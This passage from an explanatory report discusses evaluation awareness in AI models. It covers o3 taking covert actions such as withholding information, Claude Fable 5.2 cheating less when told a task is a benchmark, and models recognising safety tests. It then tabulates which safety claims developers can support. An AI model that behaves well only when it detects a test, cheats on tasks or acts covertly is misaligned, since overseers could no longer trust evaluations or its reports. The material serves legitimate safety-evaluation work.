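In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied this problem using OpenAI's o3 model. They gave it tasks in which it had a reason to act covertly, for instance by withholding information from its user. They then trained it to reason about written principles against such behaviour before acting, and tested it again. According to Longterm Wiki, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. If both pairs of figures describe the same runs, the rise in awareness is too small to explain the whole improvement. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement would remain in real use.

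Williams and colleagues later compared GPT-5.2 in real use, in their simulation and in a set of tests for covert behaviour.

| Measurement | Real use | Simulated use | Tests for covert behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the recording as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% |
| The model's reasoning deals with how people oversee it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.87% |

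The table strongly supports using real conversations as test material. It doesn't show how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, although *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that such recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The problem isn't limited to American companies' models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports the same ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

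One way to measure the effect is to change only what the model is told. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. Adding a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a single environment, and the author calls them very tentative.

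Anthropic has looked for evaluation awareness inside its models as well as in their written reasoning. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the company's finding that this awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of test recordings for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether these choices made the model look better or worse.

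Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen at OpenAI, who tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when their reasoning correctly identified what the test was measuring, but in only 22.8% when they mistook it for a test of resistance to malicious instructions. The test cases and real cases matched only approximately, but the result suggests that developers can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed safety margin.

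According to Infobae, OpenAI also warns that a test environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Developers therefore have to recheck how realistic their tests are for every new model, just as the shuttle's developers have to recheck their simulator for a new detector.

### Which claims developers can support

The evidence supports some claims about a specified version, its permissions and its users, but not a general claim that an agent is safe.

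| Claim | Can developers support it today? |
|---|---|
| A known misbehaviour will become more or less common in ordinary chats | usually, if the change is large and they have recent usage data |
| It will occur at roughly a stated rate in such chats | yes, but with an allowance for errors of 20-fold or more |
| The agent no longer repeats a known failure | yes, for the situations replayed, if they state how many |
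| The agent rarely exceeds its permissions in tasks lasting days | no, there are too few tests of that length |
| No attacker can make the agent misbehave | no, attackers can go beyond every tested attack |
| Good behaviour in alignment tests will continue in use | no, unless they show that recognising a test makes little difference |

A defensible claim for the operator's agent might cover short tasks for the operator's own staff, with a person approving every order above a small amount. The claim would depend less on predicting the agent's behaviour if the ordering system enforced the limit and the agent could not change it. The developers would still have to test that the limit holds and count how many wrong orders the staff approve.
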